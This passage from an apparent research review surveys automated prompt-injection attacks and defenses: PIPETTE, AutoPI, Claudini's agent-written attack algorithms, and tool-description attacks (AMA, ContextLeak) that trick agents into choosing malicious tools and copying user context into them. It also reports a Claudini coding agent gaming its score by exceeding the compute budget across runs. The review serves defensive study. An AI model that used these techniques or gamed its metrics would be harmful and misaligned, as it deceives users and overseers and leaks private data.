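The attacker also gets the usual reward for success, with twice the weight, and a small reward for correct format. PIPETTE computes a separate advantage for each reward within a group of six injections. If all six succeed, the attacker can't learn anything from the success reward alone. But if one of the six also gets a coverage reward of 0.75 and the others get none, its coverage advantage is about 2.24, so the attacker can still learn to favor the new strategy.

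PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps, keeping the old records and adding new ones with scores below 0.5. A new strategy therefore soon earns little reward, and the attacker can't collect the reward again by returning to an old strategy.

He and colleagues also used the score to test their suspicion about mode collapse. For successive points in training, they built a dictionary from each attacker's successes so far and measured how well it explained ChatInject attacks. RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's stayed flat or drifted down after the first 50 steps, while PIPETTE's eventually reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama.

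PISmith's decline shows a limitation of the measure, because a growing collection can't lose strategies it already contains. The researchers suggest that frequently repeated strategies may crowd rarer ones out of the dictionary. If so, the score depends on how common a strategy is as well as whether it is present. Frequency may still matter for training, because an agent probably learns little from a strategy that appears once in 7,000 examples. The researchers have not checked the grader's ratings against human judgments.

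### Does coverage explain the robustness?

Agents trained on PIPETTE's attacks had the lowest worst-case attack success in all four setups. On Qwen3-4B, the rate was 20.0% after reinforcement learning and 2.5% after imitation, and on Llama it was 10.0% and 5.0%. Their benign utility was higher than that of agents trained on either rival collection in three setups and one point below that of PISmith's in the fourth, so lost ability doesn't explain the lower attack success.

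The number of attacks does not convincingly explain the difference either, at least on Qwen3-4B. PISmith broke about 385 of the 560 pairs and collected 7,132 injections, while PIPETTE broke about 395 and collected 8,299. Despite these similar totals, the agent trained by reinforcement learning on PISmith's injections had a worst-case rate of 47.5%, compared with 20.0% for the one trained on PIPETTE's. The comparison is less even on Llama, where PIPETTE broke 41.07% of the pairs and PISmith only 27.32%, so PIPETTE's collection covered a wider range of tasks and perhaps also of strategies.

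A difference in sampling is harder to rule out. At each step, PIPETTE attacked 12 pairs with six injections each. PISmith attacked four pairs with 16 injections each, and RL-Hammer four pairs with 32. Over 250 steps, the average number of visits to each pair was

$$\frac{12\times250}{560}\approx5.4 \quad\text{for PIPETTE and}\quad \frac{4\times250}{560}\approx1.8 \quad\text{for each rival.}$$

An attacker changes as it trains, so it is likely to produce different attacks on the same task at different stages of training. PIPETTE's collection might therefore have been more varied than those of competing methods even without the coverage reward. Its attacker was also warmed up on some of AgentDojo's weaker built-in attacks, while RL-Hammer has no such warm-up.

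The clean test would be to rerun PIPETTE's attacker with the coverage reward set to zero and everything else unchanged, then train agents on both collections of attacks. The researchers' ablation covers only the defensive half of PIPETTE, and they say they have not established low coverage as the sole cause.

An earlier paper by the same team, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, comes closer to this test. The researchers ran RL-Hammer with and without a similar reward for new strategies, trained a fresh agent on the attacks from each 50-step phase, and tested each agent with ChatInject. From the first phase to the last, attack success rose from 20% to 25% without the reward and fell from 50% to 20% with it. However, the two runs started 30 points apart and ended only five points apart, and the first agent from the run without the reward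 had already reached 20%.

The same paper reports that the success rate of one unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7% after training on a mixture of static attacks and RL-Hammer's. The 25.7% appears to be the rate before any adversarial training, since the PIPETTE paper gives the same figure for the undefended model. Across all the unseen static attacks, training lowered the average success rate from 33.3% to 19.6%. Narrow training helped overall but made one weakness worse, which fits the coverage explanation. However, it was not compared with training on an equally large, more varied collection of attacks.

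He and colleagues also cite jailbreak research in which resistance to unseen attacks depended on the variety of training attacks, not only their number. Together, the evidence makes coverage a plausible partial explanation for the gain, and a better one than the size of the collection. The share of the gain that comes from the coverage reward itself is still unknown.

In the earlier paper, robustness depended on the agent's reasoning as well as the choice of attacks. Teaching the agent to reason about whether its actions served the user's task further lowered the average success rate of unseen static attacks, from 19.6% to 4.19%, and lowered genetic search's success rate from 40.0% to 27.5%. PIPETTE's defensive half builds on this result.

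### Training the agent to check its actions

PIPETTE first has the agent write its own examples of careful reasoning and learn from them. Before each action, the agent makes two checks:

- whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect the task;
- whether every planned tool call serves a goal that the user authorized.

An agent may use data from a tool result to pursue the user's goal, but may not adopt a new goal because of it. If the user requests a payment, for example, the agent can get the amount from an invoice, but can't treat the invoice as a reason to pay someone else.

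Reinforcement learning then gives the agent the usual reward for the outcome and an additional reward for the two checks, which a judge model scores. A quarter of the training tasks contain no injection.

To assign credit within a run, PIPETTE uses something the developer knows during training, namely which text is the injection. After the agent has written an action, PIPETTE calculates how likely the same tokens would have been with two different hints in the context. Both hints quote the injection. One tells the agent to ignore it and the other tells the agent to follow it. Each token then gets the score

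$$r_{\text{tok}}=\log\frac{P(\text{token}\mid\text{ignore the injection})}{P(\text{token}\mid\text{follow the injection})}.$$

Suppose the token that starts an unauthorized email has a probability of 0.1 with the "ignore" hint and 0.6 with the "follow" hint. Its score is $\ln(0.1/0.6)\approx-1.8$. A token that starts the summary the user wanted might have these probabilities reversed, for a score of +1.8. PIPETTE subtracts the average score, limits extreme values, multiplies the result by 0.1 and adds it to the advantage for the whole run. This shifts credit away from tokens that serve the attacker and toward those that serve the user. The two hints share a format so that their effects on the agent's formatting mostly cancel out.

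The ablation on Qwen3-4B used ChatInject as the attack.

| Training on PIPETTE's collection | Attack success | User tasks completed under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| Reinforcement learning on outcomes only | 3.57% | 45.48% | 59.79% |
| With the two checks | 2.38% | 56.90% | 60.82% |
| With the checks and token scores | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

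Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for nearly all of the drop in attack success. The checks and token scores mainly help the agent finish the user's work.

Benign utility rose from 61.86% before training to 64.95% at the end. On AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, that is 63 completed tasks instead of 60, too small a difference to count as an improvement. But PIPETTE did avoid the losses seen with the other training methods. On the three other models in the study, benign utility after training was within one task of its original value.

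### PIPETTE against static and adaptive attacks

Static attacks almost never worked on the trained agents. Across five attack types on AgentDojo, average success fell from 33.29% to 0.48% on Qwen3-4B and from 13.48% to 0.43% on Llama. On Agent Security Bench, a separate set of agent tasks, the averages after training were 0.70% and 0.50%. The weakest AgentDojo result was on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, where static attacks succeeded 2.24% of the time, down from 47.29%.

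The iterative-adaptive tests used the same 40 vulnerable pairs as before, with up to about 250 attempts per pair. Each cell shows attack success before and after PIPETTE's training.

| Agent | TAP | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% → 0% | 17.5% → 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.0% → 2.5% | 70.0% → 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.0% → 5.0% | 92.5% → 10.0% |

PIPETTE did better than the other trained defenses on the same models. Genetic search succeeded in 12.5% of cases against Meta-SecAlign on Llama and in 30.0% against a newer defense, SecOPD, on Qwen3.6-27B. But with PIPETTE, Qwen3.6-27B completed fewer user tasks under genetic search, 90.0% compared with 97.5% before.

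These searches were probably much weaker than the ones a determined attacker could run, because the attacker and judge models had only four billion parameters each. When Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the injections, genetic search succeeded in 96% of scenarios against the larger Meta-SecAlign model. The searches here had a success rate of 12.5% against the smaller version. The tasks and model sizes also differed, but such a large gap suggests that the search accounted for much of it.

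The searches also had no instructions specific to PIPETTE, even though He and colleagues assume in their threat model that the attacker knows the defense. An attacker who knew about the two checks might present the injected task as something the user's request requires, a tactic that worked against several defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The adaptive results for the complete system do not include Qwen3-4B, which showed the largest gap between the PISmith and RL-Hammer collections.

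The AgentDojo tasks were new to the agents but resembled those in AgentDyn. The two benchmarks share tools for email, calendars, banking and files, and some of the attackers' goals are similar, such as sending money to an outside account. The researchers also ran only one round of attack and training, so they did not test the hardened agents against an attacker trained on them. They suspect that such an attacker might have too few successes to learn from. Using a series of increasingly robust targets, as *Climbing the Hill* does, would be one way around that problem.

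### AutoPI: searching through a list of techniques

PIPETTE builds its dictionary from whatever its attacker finds, so the dictionary is a poor common standard for comparing attackers. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses a fixed list instead. Their PIAtlas taxonomy sorts injections by how the text is written, regardless of where the attacker plants it or what the attacker wants the agent to do. Its six classes include imitation of a trusted source, obfuscation, social engineering and fictional framing. AutoPI uses a version with 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

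AutoPI, from November 2026, turns a benchmark with fixed attack templates into an adaptive attack:

1. It tries an existing template, such as AgentDojo's "important message".
2. For each sub-technique, a language model writes one short injection suited to the user's request and the attacker's goal.
3. A judge model diagnoses each failure, and the writing model produces up to three new versions in the same style.

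With 132 sub-techniques, the search makes at most $1+132\times4=529$ attempts per case. It stops at the first success and requires no training. A second version rewrites the original template up to 600 times without using the list of sub-techniques.

The main test covered nearly all of AgentDojo's 949 pairs. Qwen3.6-35B was the target and also wrote AutoPI's injections. For the success rates below, each attacker used at most as much computing power as AutoPI's full sweep, including any training, except AutoDojo, which used about three times its allotted amount. For the technique counts, the rival attackers ran for longer.

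| Attacker | Pairs broken | Techniques with a success | Average difference between successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 31 of 34 | 0.75 |
| AutoPI, template rewrites | 68.2% | 20 of 34 | not given |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 | 0.60 |
| Attacker from *Climbing the Hill* | 84.1% | 21 of 34 | 0.33 |
| AutoDojo, without Workspace | 62.2% | 21 of 34 | 0.45 |

The more successful attacker was again the less varied one. The attacker from *Climbing the Hill* broke about twice as many pairs as AutoPI's full sweep, but over 99% of its successful injections contained a claim of authority.

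The last column is the average Jaccard distance. For two injections that use the sets of techniques $A$ and $B$, it is

$$J(A,B)=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The distance between two injections is 0 if they use the same set of techniques and 1 if they share none. If one combines a claim of authority with urgency, and another combines a claim of authority with a fake error message, they share one technique out of three, so their distance is about 0.67. To identify the techniques, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 label each text three times without telling it which attacker wrote the text, and generally accepted a label if two of the three agreed.

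AutoPI's average is high partly because its sweep injections carried about two sub-technique labels each, compared with five or six for its rivals, and smaller sets of labels tend to overlap less.

The coverage measurement also risks being circular, because AutoPI searches with the same taxonomy that measures its coverage. Damianakis and Psounis made two checks. With 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI covered an average of 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and the attacker from *Climbing the Hill* 16.5. With eight successes each, PIMiner covered 14.3 techniques and AutoPI 10.1, because each of PIMiner's injections combined more techniques. AutoPI overtook PIMiner at about 60 successes.

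The other check compared text embeddings, which don't depend on the taxonomy. AutoPI's and PIMiner's injections were about equally varied according to one embedding model, and PIMiner's were more varied according to another. On the harder pairs, which AgentDojo's template had failed to break, AutoPI's were more varied according to both models. The same was true on the much smaller IPIArena benchmark, but there PIMiner's injections used more techniques, with 16.9 in eight successes compared with 8.8 for AutoPI.

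AutoPI's results on a stronger model rest on very few cases. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, it broke 6 of 97 pairs, while PIMiner and the attacker from *Climbing the Hill* broke 5 each and the unchanged AgentDojo template broke 4.

The researchers did not train an agent on AutoPI's attacks, so their results don't show whether its wider coverage would improve robustness. They propose training agents on the attacks collected by AutoPI and by competing methods, with matched budgets, then testing the agents against unseen adaptive attacks. This comparison would help fill the gap left by PIPETTE's experiments.

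### Google's reward for new techniques

Commercial developers also look for variety. Damianakis and Psounis, citing Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), report that Google rewards the red-teaming system for Gemini 4 when it finds fundamentally different manipulation techniques rather than just new wordings. They say Google gives neither its list of strategies nor any coverage figures, so outsiders can't compare the variety of its attacks with that of PIPETTE or AutoPI.

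They also cite Google's report, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash still resisted in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts by an adaptive attacker. When the attacker had to use one particular technique, which fakes the structure of a conversation, the model resisted in only 36%. Narrowing the search made the attack more successful, so the general search had evidently not exhausted that technique.

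## Claudini: coding agents that write new attack algorithms

In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) searched for algorithms that produce injections, whereas the attackers described so far, from TAP to AutoPI, search for the injections themselves. They gave AI coding agents a library of published attack methods and had them write, test and improve new ones. The language model writes only a program of the same kind as GCG, the gradient search that swaps one token at a time, and that program finds the injection.

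The paper appeared in March 2026, and the figures below come from the November revision unless stated otherwise.

### The loop

An attack method $M$ takes a model $P_\theta$ and a target string $t$, and returns a short token sequence that should make the model output $t$. The agents look for the method

$$M^{*}=\arg\min_{M}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(M(P_\theta,t_j)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss that GCG also uses. The average over $n$ targets matters because a method that works on only one string is of little use.

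One round goes as follows:

1. The agent reads the code and results of earlier methods, along with its own notes.
2. It writes a new method as a program.
3. A scoring script runs the program on the training targets with a fixed amount of computing and reports the loss.
4. The agent studies the result, notes what to try next and starts again.

Each new method joins the library, so later rounds can build on it. The design follows *autoresearch*, a project by Andrej Karpathy in which a coding agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model. *AutoRISE* (2026) applies a similar loop to jailbreaks. Its agent edits a program containing the whole attack strategy and keeps or reverts each edit according to its score.

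Most experiments used Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and some used GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 or GLM-5.1. The loop ran without supervision, but the researchers could step in if an agent got stuck or began to game the score.

The library started with 33 methods published between 2019 and 2026. The researchers removed components that help only with jailbreaks, such as rewards from a judge model, and compared the methods purely on how well they force an exact output. A method can therefore rank low here and still be a good attack. The gradient-free search by Nurlanov and colleagues, for example, did well on jailbreaks but came near the bottom.

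In a separate jailbreak experiment on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that screens requests, the best agent-written method succeeded on 80% of held-out queries, compared with 48% for the best earlier method.

### Practice on random strings

In the work that led to the prompt-injection result, the agent had to write a method that finds 15 tokens that make a model output 10 randomly chosen tokens, a task unrelated to injections. Random strings have no meaning for a method to exploit, so a low loss should reflect good optimization. The one shortcut is to spell out the target and ask the model to repeat it, which can fit in 15 tokens. Among the agents, only GPT-5.5 found it.

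Opus 4.6 ran 100 experiments with five training strings. The first 19 used Qwen-2.5-7B, the next 44 used Llama-2-7B, and the last 37 used Gemma-7B. The researchers switched to the next model whenever progress stalled, to encourage methods that work on more than one model.

To improve the earlier methods, they also used Optuna, a standard program for tuning an algorithm's numerical settings, to run 100 trials on each of 25 methods. The next table shows the average loss on new random strings, where lower is better. The agent's version 82 tied with one other for the best average, and I-GCG, a descendant of GCG, had the best average among the tuned methods.

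| Model | Used in development | I-GCG, tuned | Best earlier method on this model | Agent's version 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Yes | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | Yes | 3.16 | 3.05 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | Yes | 3.27 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | No | 1.86 | 0.27 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | No | 2.01 | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Average | | 2.51 | | 1.85 |

If the loss is an average per token, as in the researchers' pseudocode, the improvement on Qwen-2.5-7B from 2.24 to 0.27 raises the typical probability of each target token from about 11% to about 76%.

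It is also uneven across models. On Llama-2-7B, none of the agent's leading versions matched even untuned I-GCG, which had a loss of 3.69, although the agent had run more experiments on that model than on any other. Picking the best of several dozen earlier methods for each model in hindsight favors the earlier methods, but an attacker with access to the weights could do the same by running several and keeping the best result. The agent's methods are better on average, but the older ones are still worth running.

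### Results on Meta-SecAlign

The researchers then applied the finished methods to Meta-SecAlign, the Llama model trained to ignore injections. The test used 50 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a collection of everyday requests that come with a document. Each document contained a plain command to print the word "Hacked", followed by a suffix that the attack method optimized. An attack succeeded if the model printed the word.

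Each search could use $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations on the 8B version of the model and $10^{18}$ on the 70B version. A step on the 70B version takes about nine times as many operations, so both searches got a similar number of steps.

Against the 70B model, version 82 succeeded in all 50 cases, while the best Optuna-tuned method succeeded in 41 (82%). Chen and colleagues had measured a 47% success rate for GCG in their own AlpacaFarm test.

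In the first version of the paper, Panfilov and colleagues also reported 100% for the agent, but only 56% for the best baseline. In the revised version, the agent's lead shrank from 22 cases to nine, entirely because the baseline was stronger. Any comparison between a new attack and old ones depends on how much effort went into the old ones.

The agent had never worked on Meta-SecAlign, so the test was held out in that sense. However, the researchers included version 63 in their final comparisons partly because it did well on Meta-SecAlign, though it had narrowly missed their usual cutoff. The 100% and 82% figures are also each the best result among several candidates.

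Panfilov and colleagues transferred only the algorithm, which ran a new search for each of the 50 documents using Meta-SecAlign's own weights. Their result therefore doesn't remove an attacker's need for those weights. In the GCG experiments by Hofer and colleagues, "transfer" instead meant moving finished text between models.

### Known parts in new combinations

Version 63, which also reached 100% on the 70B model, contains no new component. It combines ADC, a 2024 method that searches over blends of tokens before settling on single ones, with a gradient adjustment from I-GCG, and changes three numerical settings. Kimi K2.6 independently arrived at the same combination with different settings. The researchers suspect that this combination is a local optimum, meaning that small changes can't improve it but better solutions may exist elsewhere.

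Most of the agents' progress came from such recombination and from tuning. The few new ideas were mainly ways to restart progress when a search stalled, such as randomly changing the best sequence found so far.

The researchers tested how much the agents' results depended on the library by starting some runs with GCG alone. These agents still had internet access but were not prompted to look for published methods.

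| Agent | Best training loss with 33 methods | Best training loss with GCG only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

Even the 2.12 result depended partly on earlier work, because Opus 4.6 found another published method online and used it. GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings. Human researchers therefore supplied nearly all the ideas, and the agents contributed by quickly trying many combinations of them.

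Panfilov and colleagues think the setup may be partly responsible. Each round is a complete attack run with one score at the end, whereas a human researcher would stop midway, check why a search was stalling and test part of an idea. They regard their results as a lower bound on what research agents can do. Both agents in the table also have newer successors.

### Comparison with ordinary tuning

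Even if the agents mostly recombine and tune existing methods, the agent did better here than Optuna, a conventional tuning program. Its sixth method beat the best result from all 2,500 of Optuna's trials.

Optuna also overfitted, as its loss kept falling on the training strings but stalled on new ones. The clearest case is ADC, where tuning on Qwen-2.5-7B lowered the loss on that model from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised the average over the five models from 4.47 to 6.03. The agent had an advantage because it worked on three models, while Optuna had only one.

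Optuna could tune a method's settings but couldn't combine two methods. The agent could do both, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of combining methods from the effect of tuning settings. Running Optuna on the combination of ADC and the gradient adjustment would separate them.

Results on other tasks are mixed on whether agents beat tuning programs. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave each method three runs of 24 hours of computing on Karpathy's original task in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* The score measures how well the small language model predicts text, and lower is better. Opus 4.6, which could edit the code, lowered the score from about 0.991 to 0.9770, effectively tying with a classical tuner that reached 0.9768. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which Opus 4.6 could revise some of a classical tuner's proposals.

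*Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) reports that classical tuning matched or beat autoresearch on three of four datasets, though it ran autoresearch only once on each. But *Automating ML for Science* (2026) found that tuning alone recovered only a small fraction of the agents' gains on a set of scientific problems.

The results may disagree because the two problems differed in how many structural changes were left to try. The 33 attack methods come from separate papers, and many pairs of them had probably never been tried together. Karpathy's training code was a single program that already worked well, so there may have been less to gain from changing anything but its settings.

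### Gaming the score

An agent that can edit code can also find ways to lower the reported loss without writing a better method. This happened in one jailbreak run, which produced 189 versions. From version 97, the agent tried many random starting points and wrote the best one into the program. From version 140, it started each run from the previous run's final sequence. Each run stayed within its budget, but the search now spanned several runs and exceeded that budget in total.

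The best legitimate loss had been about 1.19. The first trick lowered it to 0.60 and the second to 0.03. The two tricks and their tuned variants account for 92 of the 189 versions, so about half of the run went into improvements that were not real.

The researchers flagged these versions and left them out of the reported results. The training score alone would have been misleading, because it improved fastest when the agent had stopped working on the algorithm. Held-out targets help because a starting point chosen for one query has no particular advantage on the next.

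### From a printed word to an agent's task

The 100% result on Meta-SecAlign-70B shows that the model's training left a weakness that a gradient-based search can reliably find. For several reasons, it is much weaker evidence about whether an attacker could take over a commercial agent.

The most obvious is that the method needs the weights of the exact model it attacks.

The attack also worked on token sequences directly, whereas a real attacker can only plant text. Unlike Hofer and colleagues, Panfilov and colleagues did not reject suffixes whose tokens changed after conversion to text, and they note that some of their suffixes may not survive the conversion. They also ran both the search and the test on a compressed copy of the 70B model, with its weights rounded to four bits.

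The goal of an attack on an agent also differs from making a model print one word, which requires a single output that the attacker knows in advance. In an agent task, what the model has to write at the third step may depend on what the tools returned at the first two, in which case a loss on a fixed string doesn't measure success.

Showing that Meta-SecAlign fails on agent tasks requires attacking agents, as Nasr and colleagues did with their genetic search. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of attack on a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, with up to 800 attempts on each of 80 cases. The attack succeeded in 81.3% of cases without a defense and in 78.8% after Meta-SecAlign's training, a difference of two cases. Their own training method, which uses stronger injections and a different loss, reduced the success rate to 8.8%.

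They assume that real attackers lack the weights, and add that gradient methods produce unreadable text that a filter for improbable wording can easily catch. Claudini's results weaken the claim about unreadable text, since many of the suffixes found for Meta-SecAlign contain readable fragments that resemble injections written by people. The assumption about weights holds for closed models but not for Meta-SecAlign or the *SecPO* models, whose weights anyone can download. An attacker who learned that a company used one of these models could run the search on their own copy.

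Searching for new methods is affordable too. Each run used five data-center GPUs and an ordinary subscription, which was \$200 for Claude Code. With GPT-5.5, an experiment took about 19 minutes on average, so 100 experiments would take around 32 hours.

Panfilov and colleagues argue that surviving this kind of automated attack should be the "minimum bar" for any new defense. That seems reasonable for defenses with public weights, as long as the tests still include older attacks. A developer who tested a defense of Llama-2-7B against only the agent's methods would have missed stronger, older attacks.

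## Automatically written tool descriptions that mislead agents

Every tool comes with a name, a description and a list of parameters, which are in the agent's context from the first step. An attacker who writes this text doesn't have to wait for the agent to open a planted email. Several automated attacks generate this text to make agents pass private data to the attacker's tool or choose it over a legitimate one.

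### How an agent chooses a tool

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Define tools*, software inserts the definitions of all available tools into Claude's system prompt, ahead of the developer's own instructions. The model compares the user's request with the descriptions, then names a tool and fills in its parameters. The guide calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance". The model normally doesn't see the tool's code, so it can't check whether a description is true.

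A model trained to ignore commands in tool results can't ignore tool descriptions in the same way, because it relies on them to decide when and how to use each tool.

The attacker in this setting publishes a tool and needs somebody to install it. Many tools now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside software, and several public sites list them. The attacker controls the tool's text and code but doesn't know the user's request or the other installed tools. Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, write the search for a description as

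$$\arg\max_{d_t}\ \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mathbb{Q}}\big[\mathcal{M}(q,\{d_1,\dots,d_{n-1}\}\cup\{d_t\})=d_t\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Delta(d_t,d_b)\le\eta.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the agent, which picks one of $n$ tools for the request $q$. The bracket equals 1 if the agent picks the attacker's description $d_t$ and 0 otherwise. The search maximizes the average of this value over many wordings of the same request. The condition on the right keeps $d_t$ close in meaning to $d_b$, the description of an honest tool.

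### The Attractive Metadata Attack

The Attractive Metadata Attack (AMA), from August 2025, searches by revising a tool's metadata, meaning its name, description and parameters:

1. A language model writes a batch of candidates.
2. The program offers them to an agent and scores them by how often the agent chooses the tool.
3. The model receives earlier candidates with their scores as examples and writes the next batch.

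The attack needs no access to the agent's weights, and the candidates contain no explicit commands. AMA's developers tested it in ten simulated settings, including finance, health care and online shopping, with agents built on four models. They report that the agents called the malicious tool 81% to 95% of the time. The table compares AMA with metadata that a language model wrote from a prompt, without the search.

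| Agent's model | No search, setting known | AMA, setting known | No search, setting unknown | AMA, setting unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% | 95.6% | 73.8% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.4% | 94.8% | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 86.4% | 94.5% | 25.6% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.4% | 81.4% | 6.8% | 23.1% |

The published range applies only to an attacker who knows the agent's field and its tools. Even for that attacker, the search added 4 to 12 percentage points, and most of the success came from initially asking a model for appealing metadata.

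The malicious tools had parameters for private facts, and an agent that called one of these tools nearly always filled them in. Users had little reason to notice, since agents on the three open models still completed at least 97% of their tasks when the attacker knew the setting.

Rewriting the user's request, a defense against injected commands, had almost no effect on AMA. A warning in the system prompt lowered AMA's success rate by at most 7 points when the attacker knew the setting, but by 22 points on Gemma and 19 on Llama when the attacker didn't. The warning was therefore more useful than the main results suggest.

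Dai and colleagues later retested AMA on Llama 3.3 70B. With tools from real MCP servers, AMA succeeded 73% of the time when the agent had 10 tools and 72% when it had 20. On MetaTool, an older benchmark, the rates were 54% and 52%. The agent always had a benign tool available for the same job. An agent choosing at random between the two would pick the malicious one half the time, so AMA's wording may have made little difference on MetaTool.

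Their search did better, succeeding about 88% of the time on both benchmarks with 10 tools and 80% with 20. When three legitimate tools could do the job, it succeeded 76% of the time, whereas an agent choosing at random among the four would pick the malicious tool 25% of the time. AMA's feedback records only whether the agent chose the malicious tool. The newer search also records whether the agent instead chose the legitimate tool, an unrelated tool or no tool, and it revises the description differently in each case.

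### ContextLeak: getting chosen and getting the data

A malicious tool normally sees only what the agent puts in its parameters, not the conversation between the user and the agent. In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained an attacker model to write tool descriptions intended to make the agent choose the tool and copy its own context into the call. They tried to extract the user's request, the conversation history and the list of installed tools.

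The attacker, Qwen3-8B, learned by reinforcement learning on 800 simulated users, each with three to five honest tools. Its reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}1+R_{\text{arg}} & \text{if the agent chooses the tool,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $R_{\text{arg}}$ measures how much of the context arrived. For requests and conversations,

$$R_{\text{arg}}=0.5\left(1-\frac{\text{Lev}(C,A)}{\max(|C|,|A|)}\right)+0.5\,\exp\left(-3\,\frac{\big||C|-|A|\big|}{\max(|A|,1)}\right).$$

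$C$ is the true context, $A$ is the text the agent passed to the tool, and the vertical bars give lengths in words. $\text{Lev}$ is the Levenshtein distance, the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. Suppose the context has 100 words and the agent copies the first 80 exactly. The first bracket is 0.80 and the exponential is about 0.47, so $R_{\text{arg}}$ is about 0.64 and the whole reward is about 1.64. If the agent chose the tool but passed it almost nothing, the reward would be about 1. The attacker can therefore learn to get its tool chosen before it learns to obtain the data.

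Like PIMiner, ContextLeak also keeps written notes. After each attempt, another model summarizes the strategy and sorts it into one of three categories: the tool wasn't chosen, it was chosen but obtained too little data, or it fully succeeded. The attacker's next prompt includes a random sample from all three categories, which is meant to keep the attacker from repeating one trick.

In the main test, the attacker's practice agent and the victims' agents all used Qwen3-8B. "Match" in the table is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the true context and the text passed to the tool. It counts only cases in which the agent chose the tool.

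| Attack | Tool chosen (request) | Match (request) | Tool chosen (history) | Match (history) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextLeak | 92% | 0.99 | 89% | 0.85 |
| ContextLeak without notes | 88% | 0.99 | 80% | 0.83 |
| ToolHijacker | 85% | 0.74 | 83% | 0.54 |
| AMA | 34% | 0.20 | 27% | 0.07 |
| TAP | 20% | 0.70 | 17% | 0.58 |

ToolHijacker, an earlier method, uses tree search to find descriptions that get a tool chosen. Agents chose its tools almost as often as ContextLeak's, but it obtained much less of the conversation. Multiplying the two history columns gives an average recovery of about 0.76 for ContextLeak and 0.45 for ToolHijacker. When the target was the tool list, agents chose ContextLeak's tool 86% of the time and revealed 65% of the other tools' names on average.

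The comparison with TAP and AMA is less fair. ContextLeak's training used

$$512\times300=153{,}600$$

candidate descriptions, while TAP's settings allowed about 150 per search. Both TAP and AMA also had an eight-billion-parameter model as writer and judge, which probably held TAP back in particular. AMA's original tests had extracted most of the user's request from all four models when the attacker knew the setting, so the adapted version was probably much weaker than the original.

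### Transfer and defenses

Descriptions developed on Qwen3-8B also worked on other models. Agents running on GPT-5.1 chose the malicious tool in 67% to 85% of cases, depending on the data it was designed to obtain, and those running on GPT-4.1 did so in 56% to 65%. Readable text may help attacks transfer between models, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. *ToolFlood* (2026) reports that ToolHijacker can succeed less often when the attacker develops the attack on a different kind of model from the victim's.

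ContextLeak did much worse on a commercial product. Jia and colleagues trained an attacker against Qwen3.5-9B and tried 100 of its tools on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent had 20 tools to choose from and picked the malicious one in 22 cases. When it did, it passed on most of the conversation, with a match of 0.77. The model and the number of tools both differed from the main test, so we can't tell which caused the drop.

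The researchers then tested models trained to resist injections, all derived from Llama 3 8B. For attacks on the user's request, the original model chose the malicious tool 43% of the time. StruQ's training lowered this to 8% and SecAlign's to 10%, but Meta-SecAlign's left it at 42%. Tool descriptions probably fall outside the untrusted-text role used in Meta-SecAlign's training.

Jia and colleagues attribute the improvement under StruQ and SecAlign mainly to weaker tool use. That explanation looks incomplete, because the agent's rate of choosing the right tool for ordinary requests fell only from 18% to 15% with StruQ and 17% with SecAlign. The quality of the inputs it wrote fell more, from 3.55 on a ten-point scale to 2.83 and 2.57 respectively. Because the model usually picks the wrong tool, it is also a poor stand-in for the agents people use.

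Four detectors scanned 200 of ContextLeak's descriptions and missed at least 97% of them. One detector, MCPScan, can also analyze a tool's code, but the test tools contained only harmless placeholder code. A working attack would have to send the data somewhere, which would give defenders another chance to notice it.

### Chord: testing 66 published tools

The malicious tools in AMA and ContextLeak mostly compete with honest ones. A malicious tool can also be described as a helper for an honest tool, for example as preparing its input or checking its output, so that the agent runs both. In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Cui and colleagues built an analyzer called Chord to find published tools that an attacker could exploit this way. They collected 281 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular kits for building agents, and tested the 66 they could run without paid accounts or elaborate setups.

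The 66 tools are the victims in this test. Chord doesn't look for malicious tools that someone has already published. For each victim, it proceeds as follows:

1. A language model writes two malicious companions, one meant to run before the victim and one after it.
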